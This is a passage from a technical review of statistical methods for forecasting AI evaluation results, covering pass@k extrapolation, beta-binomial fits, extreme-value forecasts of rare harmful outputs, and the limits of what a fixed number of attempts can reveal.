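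Because the hidden scores come from the same runs as the visible ones, a backtest can overstate how well the curve predicts. In the three-score example, 20 of the 30 points at 10M were already present at 3.16M, so a correct forecast of 30% predicts only the last 10. Evaluators can avoid this overlap by fitting the curve to half of the runs and testing it on the other half. They should also compare its error with that of simple forecasts, such as no further improvement or a straight line through the last two points. If they try ten formulas and report the one with the smallest error, they need fresh data to measure how well it predicts.

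Even a perfect backtest may be weak evidence about scores at a much larger budget. If we hide the score at 10M tokens in the example, a log-linear curve through the other two scores predicts it exactly, but the true curve could still be the logistic with a 40% ceiling. At 20M tokens, the two curves predict 36.0% and 34.1%, a difference too small for 100 runs to detect. At 100M, they differ by 11 points. The forecasts by Zhu, Khatri and Cheng and their colleagues reached between 1.8 and 2.8 times the fitted budget, so they provide no direct evidence about forecasts at 10 or 100 times the budget.

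### Averaging several curves

An evaluator who cannot choose between formulas can average their forecasts, giving more weight to formulas that fit the data better or did better in backtests. The stated uncertainty then includes the spread between the forecasts. This is safer than picking one curve and reporting only its error bar.

All four curves in the example fit the data perfectly, so fit gives no reason to weight them differently. Equal weights give 41% at 100M tokens and 48% at 1 billion. But these averages depend on which curves the evaluator included. Without the log-linear curve, the forecast for 1 billion tokens falls to 41%. The range of 33% to 70% is more informative here than the average.

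Backtesting and averaging cannot reveal a change that begins above the highest tested budget. All four formulas are smooth, so their weighted average is too. None would predict that a group of tasks becomes solvable only at 30M tokens, and a backtest that hides the results between 5M and 10M would not expose this failure. Zhu and colleagues saw long plateaus and sudden jumps on individual tasks, which disappeared when they averaged over many tasks. They warn that their logistic curve can fail when tasks have bottlenecks or long chains of prerequisites, or when more time makes new kinds of progress possible.

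Records of how the runs ended provide a check that does not depend on the curve's shape. Suppose half of the runs were unfinished at 10M tokens, as in the 20-run example. A forecast of 50% at 100M is then correct only if two in five of the unfinished runs succeed by that budget, while the logistic's forecast of 38.6% requires about one in six. The log-linear curve passes the example's upper limit of 80% at about 3.2 billion tokens, so it cannot hold beyond that point.

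## How is success over many attempts forecast from a few?

When a larger budget goes to more attempts instead of longer ones, the counting estimator gives pass@k only for k up to the number of attempts already made on each task. Forecasting pass@1,000 from 50 attempts per task requires a model of how difficulty varies among tasks.

Most of this research uses data that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) collected for *Large Language Monkeys*. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, their name for pass@k averaged over problems.

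| Model | Benchmark | pass@1 | After many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (software issues) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

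Most of their curves roughly follow the formula −log(pass@k) ≈ a k^(−b), where a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and benchmark. The formula fits some curves poorly, such as the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose by at most 0.9 points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. A pass@k forecast therefore describes real performance only where the answers can be checked, for example with software tests.

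### Why the average falls more slowly than any one task

If a model solves a task with probability p per attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. The failure rate on a single task therefore falls exponentially. The average over a benchmark can fall much more slowly, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

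Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across tasks. The average failure rate is

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

When k is large, (1 − p)ᵏ is negligible unless p is around 1/k or smaller, so only the hardest tasks matter. Suppose that f(p) is close to C p^(b−1) near zero, where C and b are positive constants. Replacing (1 − p)ᵏ with e^(−pk) and substituting u = pk gives

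1 − pass@k ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The last integral, with u running from 0 to infinity, defines the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k, so the average failure rate is a power law in k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form if the average follows a power law with exponent b. They state both results for −log(pass@k), which almost equals the failure rate when that rate is small.

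For example, suppose the success rates p of a benchmark's tasks have density 0.5 p^(−1/2), so C and b are both 0.5. The average success rate is one in three, but 10% of tasks have a success rate below 1%. The table compares this benchmark with one where every task has a success rate of one in three.

| Attempts | Failure rate, all tasks equal | Failure rate, difficulty varies | C Γ(b) k^(−b) |
|---|---|---|---|
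| 1 | 67% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% | 28% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The exponent b measures how rare very hard tasks are. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts when b = 0.5 and 10 times as many when b = 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on the Pythia models' answers to 128 MATH problems and on attempts to jailbreak several leading models (get them to do something they were trained to refuse) with 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average failure rate usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the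 average's decline.

A real benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so a power law can hold only over a limited range of k, the number of attempts. Once k is well above 1/p for the hardest task, where p is the chance of success on one attempt, the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for each single task. If some tasks are impossible, the average levels off instead.

### Fitting a line to the curve

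The simplest forecasting method is to estimate pass@k at every k up to the number of attempts made, plot the estimates on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues identify four faults in this method.

- The points are not independent, just as on a success curve. For a single task with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one value of k determines the estimates at all the others.
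- The points are not equally precise. With 100 attempts at a task that has a 1% success rate, the standard error is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100. Ordinary regression gives both the same weight.
- The benchmark may not follow a power law at all.
- Even if it does, the power law may appear only at large k. Suppose the failure rate is 0.95 k^(−0.5) + 0.05 k^(−0.1). The first term dominates early on, and a line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts 0.24% failure after a million. The true figure is 1.35%, nearly all of it from the second term.

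In their tests, the regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, which they cut to 100% before measuring the error. The predictions went that high partly because their version of the regression is a straight line for log(pass@k) against log k, which has no ceiling. The formula that Brown and colleagues fitted cannot exceed 100%, so the regression's worst errors are not direct evidence against that formula.

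### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Alternatively, one can estimate the distribution of success probabilities across tasks and calculate pass@k from it. Schaeffer and colleagues used flexible families such as the beta distribution, rescaled to match the highest observed success rate. A task with no successes has an observed rate of zero, where the densities of these distributions may be zero or infinite. They therefore divided the range of success rates into bins and chose the distribution that best matched the number of tasks in each bin. On simulated data with a known exponent b, the relative error in their estimate of b was about a tenth of that from regression.

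Kazdan and colleagues found that this binned fit is biased. When they simulated 10,000 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fit put too many tasks near zero. On real data, it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the method only to estimate the exponent, and Kazdan and colleagues extended it to make these forecasts.

Their own method fits the counts directly. It assumes that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that attempts at each task are independent. The probability of s successes in n attempts is then

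Pr(s) = C(n,s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood, and the method chooses the α and β that maximise it. The forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution:

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

For large k, the predicted failure rate is proportional to k^(−α), so α plays the part of b.

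This beta-binomial model needs no special treatment for tasks without successes. The probability of ten failures in ten attempts is 99% if p is 0.1% and 60% if p is 5%, so both values remain plausible. The other tasks' results affect how much weight each value gets.

### Spending attempts on the hardest tasks

Extra attempts at an easy task reveal almost nothing about pass@1,000, because a success rate of 25% and one of 75% both make success in 1,000 attempts practically certain. Kazdan and colleagues therefore choose each attempt as follows:

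1. Find the tasks with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among those, keep the ones with the fewest attempts, and pick one at random.
3. Make one attempt, record the result and return to the first step until the budget runs out.
4. Fit α and β to the counts and calculate pass@k.

They support the idea with a calculation for a simpler estimator, for which the best number of attempts at a task with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). This peaks at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast of pass@1,000 benefits most from attempts at tasks with a success rate of about 1 in 2,000. An evaluator doesn't know p in advance, so the rule uses the number of successes so far instead.

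Using past results to choose which task to attempt next does not distort the beta-binomial fit. Each choice depends only on recorded outcomes, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β. The regression, however, requires the same number of attempts at every task.

Adaptive sampling helps most when a benchmark has many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. In one simulation, half the tasks had a 30% success rate and half were impossible, so pass@k could never exceed 50%. When every task got the same number of attempts, the forecasts were too high and improved slowly, because impossible tasks could not be distinguished from hard ones in the data. Adaptive sampling brought the forecast close to the true value much sooner. Adaptive sampling makes little difference when most tasks are hard, because few attempts can be saved on easy ones.

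### How large the errors were

Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used for jailbreaks. The data contained 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks. The researchers used between about 1 and 100 attempts per task to forecast pass@k for k from 10 to 1,000, then compared the forecasts with values computed from all 10,000 attempts per task. In the main comparison, the total budget was 10,000 attempts across all tasks, or about 80 per task for a benchmark of 128 tasks.

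The beta-binomial model with adaptive sampling came closest to the measured values across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The paper graphs the errors on real data and gives exact figures only for a simulation with 64 tasks, 256 attempts in total and success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table gives the square roots of the pass@1,000 errors, in percentage points.

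| Method | Equal attempts per task | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Binned beta fit | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

This simulation shows the bias of the binned fit, but it is an easy test for the beta-binomial. A uniform distribution is a beta distribution, so the model's main assumption was correct. The true pass@1,000 also averages 99.9%, so guessing 100% every time would have been about as accurate.

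The results on real data are stronger evidence. Predicting 1,000 attempts from about 80 extends the budget more than twelvefold, compared with at most 2.8-fold in the tests of fitted curves for longer runs and training. But the rival methods in the main comparison gave every task the same number of attempts, and the researchers say the benefit of adaptive sampling is hard to isolate on these datasets. Even 10,000 attempts per task are too few to reliably measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000, so the data cannot test forecasts that depend on rarer successes.

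The beta distribution can also be wrong. It does not allow for a share of tasks with a success rate of exactly zero, so it always predicts that pass@k will approach 100% as k grows. The Pythia models' pass@k on CodeContests showed no sign of this after 10,000 attempts at each problem. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that adds a share of impossible tasks. More data improve the estimates of α and β, but they note that the forecast may not converge to the true pass@k if the chosen family of distributions does not match the benchmark.

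An exponent measured for one model may not apply to the next, because training changes the distribution of difficulty. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on programming and software tasks. The pass@k curve flattened when easy problems improved fastest, and giving harder problems more weight made it steeper. They call their fitted exponent an "effective slope" because it describes the measured range of k and matches the true exponent only in the limit.

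Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derives a similar result for a simple linear model whose targets vary in how predictable they are. Some hard cases come from errors that more training data would correct, and others from randomness that no training can remove. Each group has its own exponent, and the smaller one determines how failure declines at large k. More training data raises the overall exponent until only the randomness limits it. A slope measured over a few attempts may therefore reflect the group that matters less over many attempts, which is the fourth fault of regression again.

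### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

Similarly, a company deploying a model wants to know whether any of its users' billions of different queries will produce a dangerous response that testing missed. This risk depends largely on the queries most likely to cause harm, whereas pass@k at large k depends on the tasks with the lowest success probabilities.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast those probabilities with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first measure the probability p that each test query produces the behaviour, even if it never appears in an ordinary test. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a higher score. For many distributions, the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

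log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b (unrelated to the power-law constants) to the ten highest scores. One query in n then scores above −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a harm probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 6/8. The forecast harm probability is about 10^(−4.5), or 3 in 100,000, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 0.3% for the worst of a million.

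Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

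Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because it can be calculated from a model's output probabilities with little computation. A harmful answer can take many other forms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, which ordinary sampling would usually estimate as zero. The method requires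 access to the model's weights.

Those small probabilities add up over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when only its most predictable response was taken, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues, who ran these tests, also predicted the worst case among unseen queries, but only over a short range. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used 30% to predict the other 70%, so nearly every request appeared in both parts.

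Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine what happens when the test queries are less representative. They divide the error of the method used by Jones and colleagues into three main parts:

- chance variation in the highest scores, which usually makes the forecast too high;
- curvature, when the highest scores do not follow a straight line, which can push it either way;
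- a rare kind of query that is missing from the test, which makes it too low.

In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts would usually contain none of them, but a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts would not predict the attacks.

On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the worst-case risk that a response would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low, possibly because they had generated all the queries for each substance in the same way.

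Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its highest scores are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. Developers could use this approach, but an outside evaluator has to forecast the scores of the model as it is.

### When attempts are not fresh

The pass@k forecasts assume that every attempt at a task is independent and has the same chance of success. Forecasts across queries assume that test and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers change their queries after seeing the model's responses, a case that Jones and colleagues leave to later research.

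Kazdan and colleagues exclude three kinds of retry from their method: a model reflecting on its earlier failures, code repair guided by test results, and jailbreaks that adapt to previous refusals. In each case, the probability of success depends on earlier attempts.

The error can make the forecast too high or too low. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each succeed at least once 65% of the time. If feedback raises the chance by 2 percentage points after every failure, the probability of at least one success is 88%. If the model keeps reusing its first idea and the chance halves after every failure, the probability is 19%. An evaluator who measured only first attempts would forecast 65% in all three cases.

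Both patterns occur in practice: one long run with feedback beat several short ones on EdgeBench, while separate runs did better on HealthBench Hard.

An evaluator can still use these methods by treating a whole session, including feedback and retries, as one attempt. If every session starts without memory of the others, the independence assumption is reasonable again. The forecast then applies to more sessions of the same length but doesn't predict what further retries within a session would achieve.

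## What can a fixed number of attempts never reveal?

The beta-binomial forecast relies on an assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks. Singh and Singh prove that data from more tasks, with the same few attempts at each, usually cannot replace this assumption. With n attempts per task, even an unlimited number of tasks generally does not determine pass@k for k above n.

### Three benchmarks with identical results

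Suppose an evaluator makes three attempts at each task in an enormous benchmark. A quarter of the tasks have no successes, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. Several very different benchmarks would produce these results, including:

- an even spread, with success probabilities ranging evenly from 0 to 1;
- two levels, with half the tasks at 21.1% and half at 78.9% (exactly 1/2 ± 1/√12);
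- three levels, with one sixth of the tasks impossible, one sixth certain and the other two thirds at 50%.

For the even spread, the share of tasks with c successes is the integral of C(3,c) pᶜ(1 − p)³⁻ᶜ over p from 0 to 1. This equals 1/4 for every c. The next table gives the calculation for two levels.

| Successes in three attempts | Tasks at 21.1% | Tasks at 78.9% | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
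| 0 | 49.1% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 1 | 39.4% | 10.6% | 25% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 39.4% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 49.1% | 25% |

With three levels, the impossible tasks contribute 1/6 to the share of tasks with no successes, and the 50% tasks contribute 2/3 × 1/8, or 1/12, so the total is again 1/4. Only the 50% tasks can have exactly one success, so the share with exactly one is 2/3 × 3/8, also 1/4.

Adding tasks would only confirm the four equal shares, but allowing more attempts per task would distinguish the benchmarks, because their failure rates differ from the fourth attempt onwards.

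| Attempts | Failure, even spread | Failure, two levels | Failure, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | Almost 0 | 16.7% |

### What the counts determine

The theorem concerns the moments of the difficulty distribution. The j-th moment, mⱼ, is the average of pʲ over all tasks, which equals the probability that j attempts at a randomly chosen task all succeed. The chance of c successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so its average over tasks depends only on the first n moments. The calculation also works in reverse, so the counts determine those n moments and nothing else about the distribution.

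The failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which involves moments up to mₖ. After four attempts it is

1 − 4m₁ + 6m₂ − 4m₃ + m₄

All three benchmarks have m₁ = 1/2, m₂ = 1/3 and m₃ = 1/4, so the first four terms cancel and the failure rate equals m₄, which three attempts cannot measure. The failure rate is 1/5 for the even spread, 7/36 for two levels and 5/24 for three levels.

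Statisticians knew about this limit long before anyone calculated pass@k. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (Ye and Bickel, 2021) traces it to a 1963 paper by Teicher. In the same decade, the psychologist Frederic Lord was trying to estimate from short tests how ability varies in a population, which is the same problem with people in place of tasks.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a lower bound on the error in estimating the distribution of success probabilities across tasks from n attempts at each task. The error is how far, on average, the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. For any estimation method, some distribution produces an average error above 1/(4n), however many tasks there are. With ten attempts per task, the bound is 2.5 percentage points.

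Much smaller errors can matter for pass@k. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) gives the example of a task with a 1% success probability, which has a pass@256 of 92%. If the probability were 0.01%, less than one percentage point lower, pass@256 would be 2.5%.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows a similar limit for majority voting on yes-or-no questions. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly on one attempt may have a 70% chance on every question, in which case the majority of three answers would be right 78.4% of the time. Or it may always be right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, so that voting changes nothing. A second answer to each question distinguishes these cases, because both answers would be right 49% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second.

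Two answers per question reveal little about the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers. If single answers are 50% accurate and the correlation between two answers to the same question is 0.1, the vote's accuracy could fall anywhere in a range of 4.5 percentage points with three answers and 90 with an unlimited number.

### The range of possible answers

The counts limit pass@k when k exceeds n, but they do not determine it. The identified set contains every value that some distribution with the right moments could produce. Singh and Singh calculate it as a sharp interval, the narrowest that contains every possible value.

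In the three-attempt example, the failure rate after ten attempts can be anything from 4.7% (the two-level benchmark) to 16.7% (the three-level benchmark). Mixing the two benchmarks in different proportions gives every value in between without changing the counts.

For an even number of attempts, the calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the shares of tasks with 0, 1, 2, … n successes into the first n moments.
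2. Find the distribution with those moments that has n/2 + 1 levels of difficulty, one of which is impossible. It gives the highest failure rate for any k above n.
3. Find the one with the same number of levels that includes certain success instead. It gives the lowest failure rate.
4. Average (1 − p)ᵏ over each distribution.

With 16 attempts, each distribution has nine levels. Standard algorithms can find the levels without searching every possible distribution, because numerical integration uses the same mathematics to replace a continuous curve with a few weighted points.

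Ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 16 digits, was not precise enough for the calculation in any of Singh and Singh's four real examples at 32 or 64 attempts, and they used 120 digits. This need for precision suggests that the narrowest intervals depend on details of the counts that no real evaluation could measure.

### Four tests at 1,000 attempts

Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' data, with 10,000 attempts per task, to see how wide the intervals are in practice. They treated each task's observed success rate as its true probability and calculated the counts that an unlimited number of such tasks would give with 16 or 64 attempts each, so sampling error doesn't affect the results. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

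| Model and benchmark | Failure after 16 attempts | Failure after 1,000 | Range for 1,000, from 16 attempts | Range for 1,000, from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 33.1% | 6.73% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 19.3% | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.80% | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

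For the larger model on MATH, the highest failure rate compatible with 16 attempts is 2,612 times the lowest, while on CodeContests the ratio is only 1.5. But CodeContests has the widest range of the four in percentage points. Its pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%, compared with 92.5% to almost 100% for the larger model on MATH. The difference in points is more useful for estimating how many tasks a model can solve, while the ratio matters more when counting the tasks that remain unsolved.

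The ranges are wide partly because some tasks have success probabilities between about 1/k and 1/n. If a model has a 1 in 200 chance of solving a task on each attempt, it fails all n = 16 attempts 92% of the time, so the task looks much like an impossible one. Over k = 1,000 attempts, the chance that it fails every time is only 0.7%.

The number of tasks without a success does not determine the width of the interval. On GSM8K, one task was solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, and every other task had a success rate above 20%. With 64 attempts, practically all the tasks without a success would be copies of that one, so the counts determine its difficulty almost exactly. The interval is narrower than 10⁻⁴⁶ times the failure rate. On MATH, tasks with several different low success rates contribute to the failures, and the counts do not distinguish these rates as well.

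Easy tasks also affect the width, even though they contribute almost nothing to failure after 1,000 attempts. Singh and Singh kept nine hard tasks fixed in an artificial benchmark and changed only the other 119, all with success rates of at least 20%. With 16 attempts per task, the width ranged from 0.9 to 26 times the lower end of the interval. Roughly, the same n moments have to describe the whole benchmark, so a complicated mix of easy tasks leaves less information about the hard ones.

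### How many attempts are enough

Polynomial approximation helps explain why 64 attempts did so much better than 16. If a polynomial of degree n differs from (1 − p)ᵏ by at most E for every p, then the failure rate differs from the polynomial's average over tasks by at most E. The counts determine that average, so the range of possible failure rates is at most 2E wide.

*Approximating monomials using Chebyshev polynomials* (Saibaba, 2021) gives a formula for the error when a lower-degree polynomial replaces a high power. Applied to (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula limits E to the probability that the number of heads in 2k tosses of a fair coin differs from k by more than n. For pass@1,000, this limits the range to 92 points with 16 attempts per task, which is almost no limit, and to 0.8 points with 64. In general, about 2√k attempts per task keep the range below one point, or about 200 for pass@10,000.

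This rule does not limit the ratio between the highest and lowest failure rates, which can still be very large when both are small. It also makes the demanding assumption that the evaluator knows the exact share of tasks with each number of successes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that extra attempts bring their full benefit in recovering the distribution of difficulty only if the number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of attempts. A benchmark with 128 tasks therefore cannot achieve the narrow 64-attempt ranges in the table.

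The same limit applies to the power laws of the previous section. Singh and Singh construct two benchmarks that give identical counts with 64 attempts per task, and both failure rates eventually fall in proportion to 1/k. The rates differ by about 1% after 1,000 attempts, but one is about half the other by 10,000 and eventually a fifth of it. In another of their examples even the exponents differ, so we cannot infer the long-run decline in failure from a power law fitted to 64 attempts without a further assumption.

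### Checking the beta-binomial forecast

Many distributions may be compatible with the counts, and fitting a beta-binomial model selects one of them. Singh and Singh fitted this model to the expected counts for 64 attempts and compared its forecasts with the 10,000-attempt data.

The comparison depends on how we treat tasks with no successes. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 tasks had none in 10,000 attempts, and they may be impossible or merely very hard. For this test, the researchers smoothed the data by adding half a success and half a failure to each task's record, which gives each of the 87 tasks a success probability of about 1 in 20,000. This lowers the benchmark's failure rate after 1,000 attempts from 71.3% to about 68%.

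| Model and benchmark | Failure after 1,000 attempts, smoothed data (95% interval) | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

In three cases, the forecast was 4.5% to 29% above the upper end of the interval. On GSM8K, the lower end of the interval was more than 85 times the forecast, probably because a smooth curve fitted to 126 fairly easy tasks gives almost no probability to a single very hard one.

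The forecasts of pass@1,000 are respectable, with errors between 0.2 and 4.2 points, but they could be badly misleading about failure rates. The GSM8K forecast implies one failure in 100,000 tasks, while the data imply about one in 500. The test also leaves out the adaptive sampling that Kazdan and colleagues recommend.

A forecast can fall outside the identified set, because a beta distribution has two parameters and cannot match 64 moments exactly. Such a forecast conflicts with the counts themselves. One inside the set is compatible with them, but so is every other value in the set. Singh and Singh therefore recommend reporting three kinds of result separately. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, they would be:

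- a direct estimate: pass@16 is 66.9%, from 16 attempts per task;
- an identified set: pass@1,000 is between 83.2% and 99.9%, given exact counts from 16 attempts;
- a model-based forecast: pass@1,000 is 91.3%, if difficulty follows the beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts.

They also ask evaluators to accompany each forecast with its accuracy on data that the fit did not use.

### Bounds from a real number of tasks

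With a limited number of tasks, an evaluator cannot simply put the observed counts into the sharp-interval calculation, because they may match no possible distribution of difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds exactly once in two attempts on six of ten tasks. For a task with success probability p, the chance of exactly one success is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%, so no distribution of difficulty has an expected share of 60%. Vinayak and colleagues note that this kind of mismatch occurs very often.

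The full solution is to find every set of expected counts that is plausible given the data, calculate the sharp interval for each, and combine the intervals. Liu does this for majority votes with two answers per question. Singh and Singh describe the procedure for pass@k but don't carry it out. They also offer a simpler bound that uses only the number of tasks with no successes.

The evaluator first calculates the exact binomial interval, from a to b, for the failure rate after n attempts. With at least the same confidence, the failure rate after k attempts lies between

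a^(k/n) and b

The upper limit holds because more attempts can never increase the failure rate. The lower limit is the failure rate if all tasks are equally hard, and any variation in difficulty raises the failure rate after k attempts. Neither limit requires an assumption about the shape of the difficulty distribution.

If 20 of 100 tasks have no success in ten attempts, the 95% interval for the rate of failure on all ten attempts is 12.7% to 29.2%. For 20 attempts, the bounds are 1.6% and 29.2%. For 100 attempts, the lower bound is about one in a billion.

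Singh and Singh simulated this bound for the four benchmarks, with 16 attempts per task and the original numbers of tasks. The typical upper limits on failure after 1,000 attempts were 41.7% and 27.5% for the two models on MATH, 4.3% for GSM8K, and 89.9% for CodeContests. All the lower limits were practically zero. The evaluator would learn only that pass@1,000 is at least as high as the lower confidence limit for pass@16.

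### When the theorem applies

Some count distributions determine pass@k for every k. Suppose that with three attempts per task, the shares of tasks with zero, one, two and three successes were exactly 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Every task would then need a success probability of 50%, because any variation would produce more tasks with all successes or all failures. Pass@10 would be 99.9% without further assumptions. But a finite sample cannot confirm that the shares have exactly these values.

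Like the pass@k forecasts, the theorem assumes that attempts at a task are independent and have the same chance of success. Liu notes that this assumption may fail if a server reuses hidden information from an earlier attempt.

The theorem does not cover adaptive sampling, which gives tasks different numbers of attempts. But Singh and Singh point out that concentrating attempts on hard tasks does not by itself determine pass@k at large k.

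The token cap also has to stay the same, because an identified set calculated at one cap would not apply at another. Yang compared a model trained by reinforcement learning with its base model on 1,000 mathematics problems. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens per attempt, the trained model did not trail the base model at any k up to 64. With a cap of about 32,000, it was ahead for small k and clearly behind for larger k. The smaller cap cut off 30.6% of the base model's attempts but only 12.2% of the trained model's.

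Finally, the theorem treats tasks as random draws from a larger pool and uses only the pooled counts. On a fixed benchmark with labelled tasks, each task's record depends on its own success probability, so different sets of probabilities imply different distributions of results. Pass@k for those tasks is therefore formally identified, but a few attempts still provide little information about the hard ones.

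## What does it show when every run fails?

The models solved some of the benchmark tasks in the previous section, but on a very hard task, every run may fail. The observed success rate is then zero, but the failures still limit how high the true rate could be.

### The upper limit after zero successes

If p is the chance of success per run, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The upper confidence limit is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to α, the accepted risk of error. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives

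upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 5%, zero successes in 20 runs give an upper limit of 13.9%. A two-sided exact interval reaches 16.8% because it allots half of the 5% to errors at the lower end, which are impossible when there are no successes.

For large n, the formula is close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% limit is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen more than 30 patients without a particular complication. Another medical note, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, notes that the full formula works at any confidence level. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

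Even when the upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is low, the chance of at least one success over many attempts can be high. After n failures, the probability that k further independent attempts all fail could be as low as α^(k/n).

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit for one attempt | Highest chance of a success in 1,000 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
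| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3.0% |
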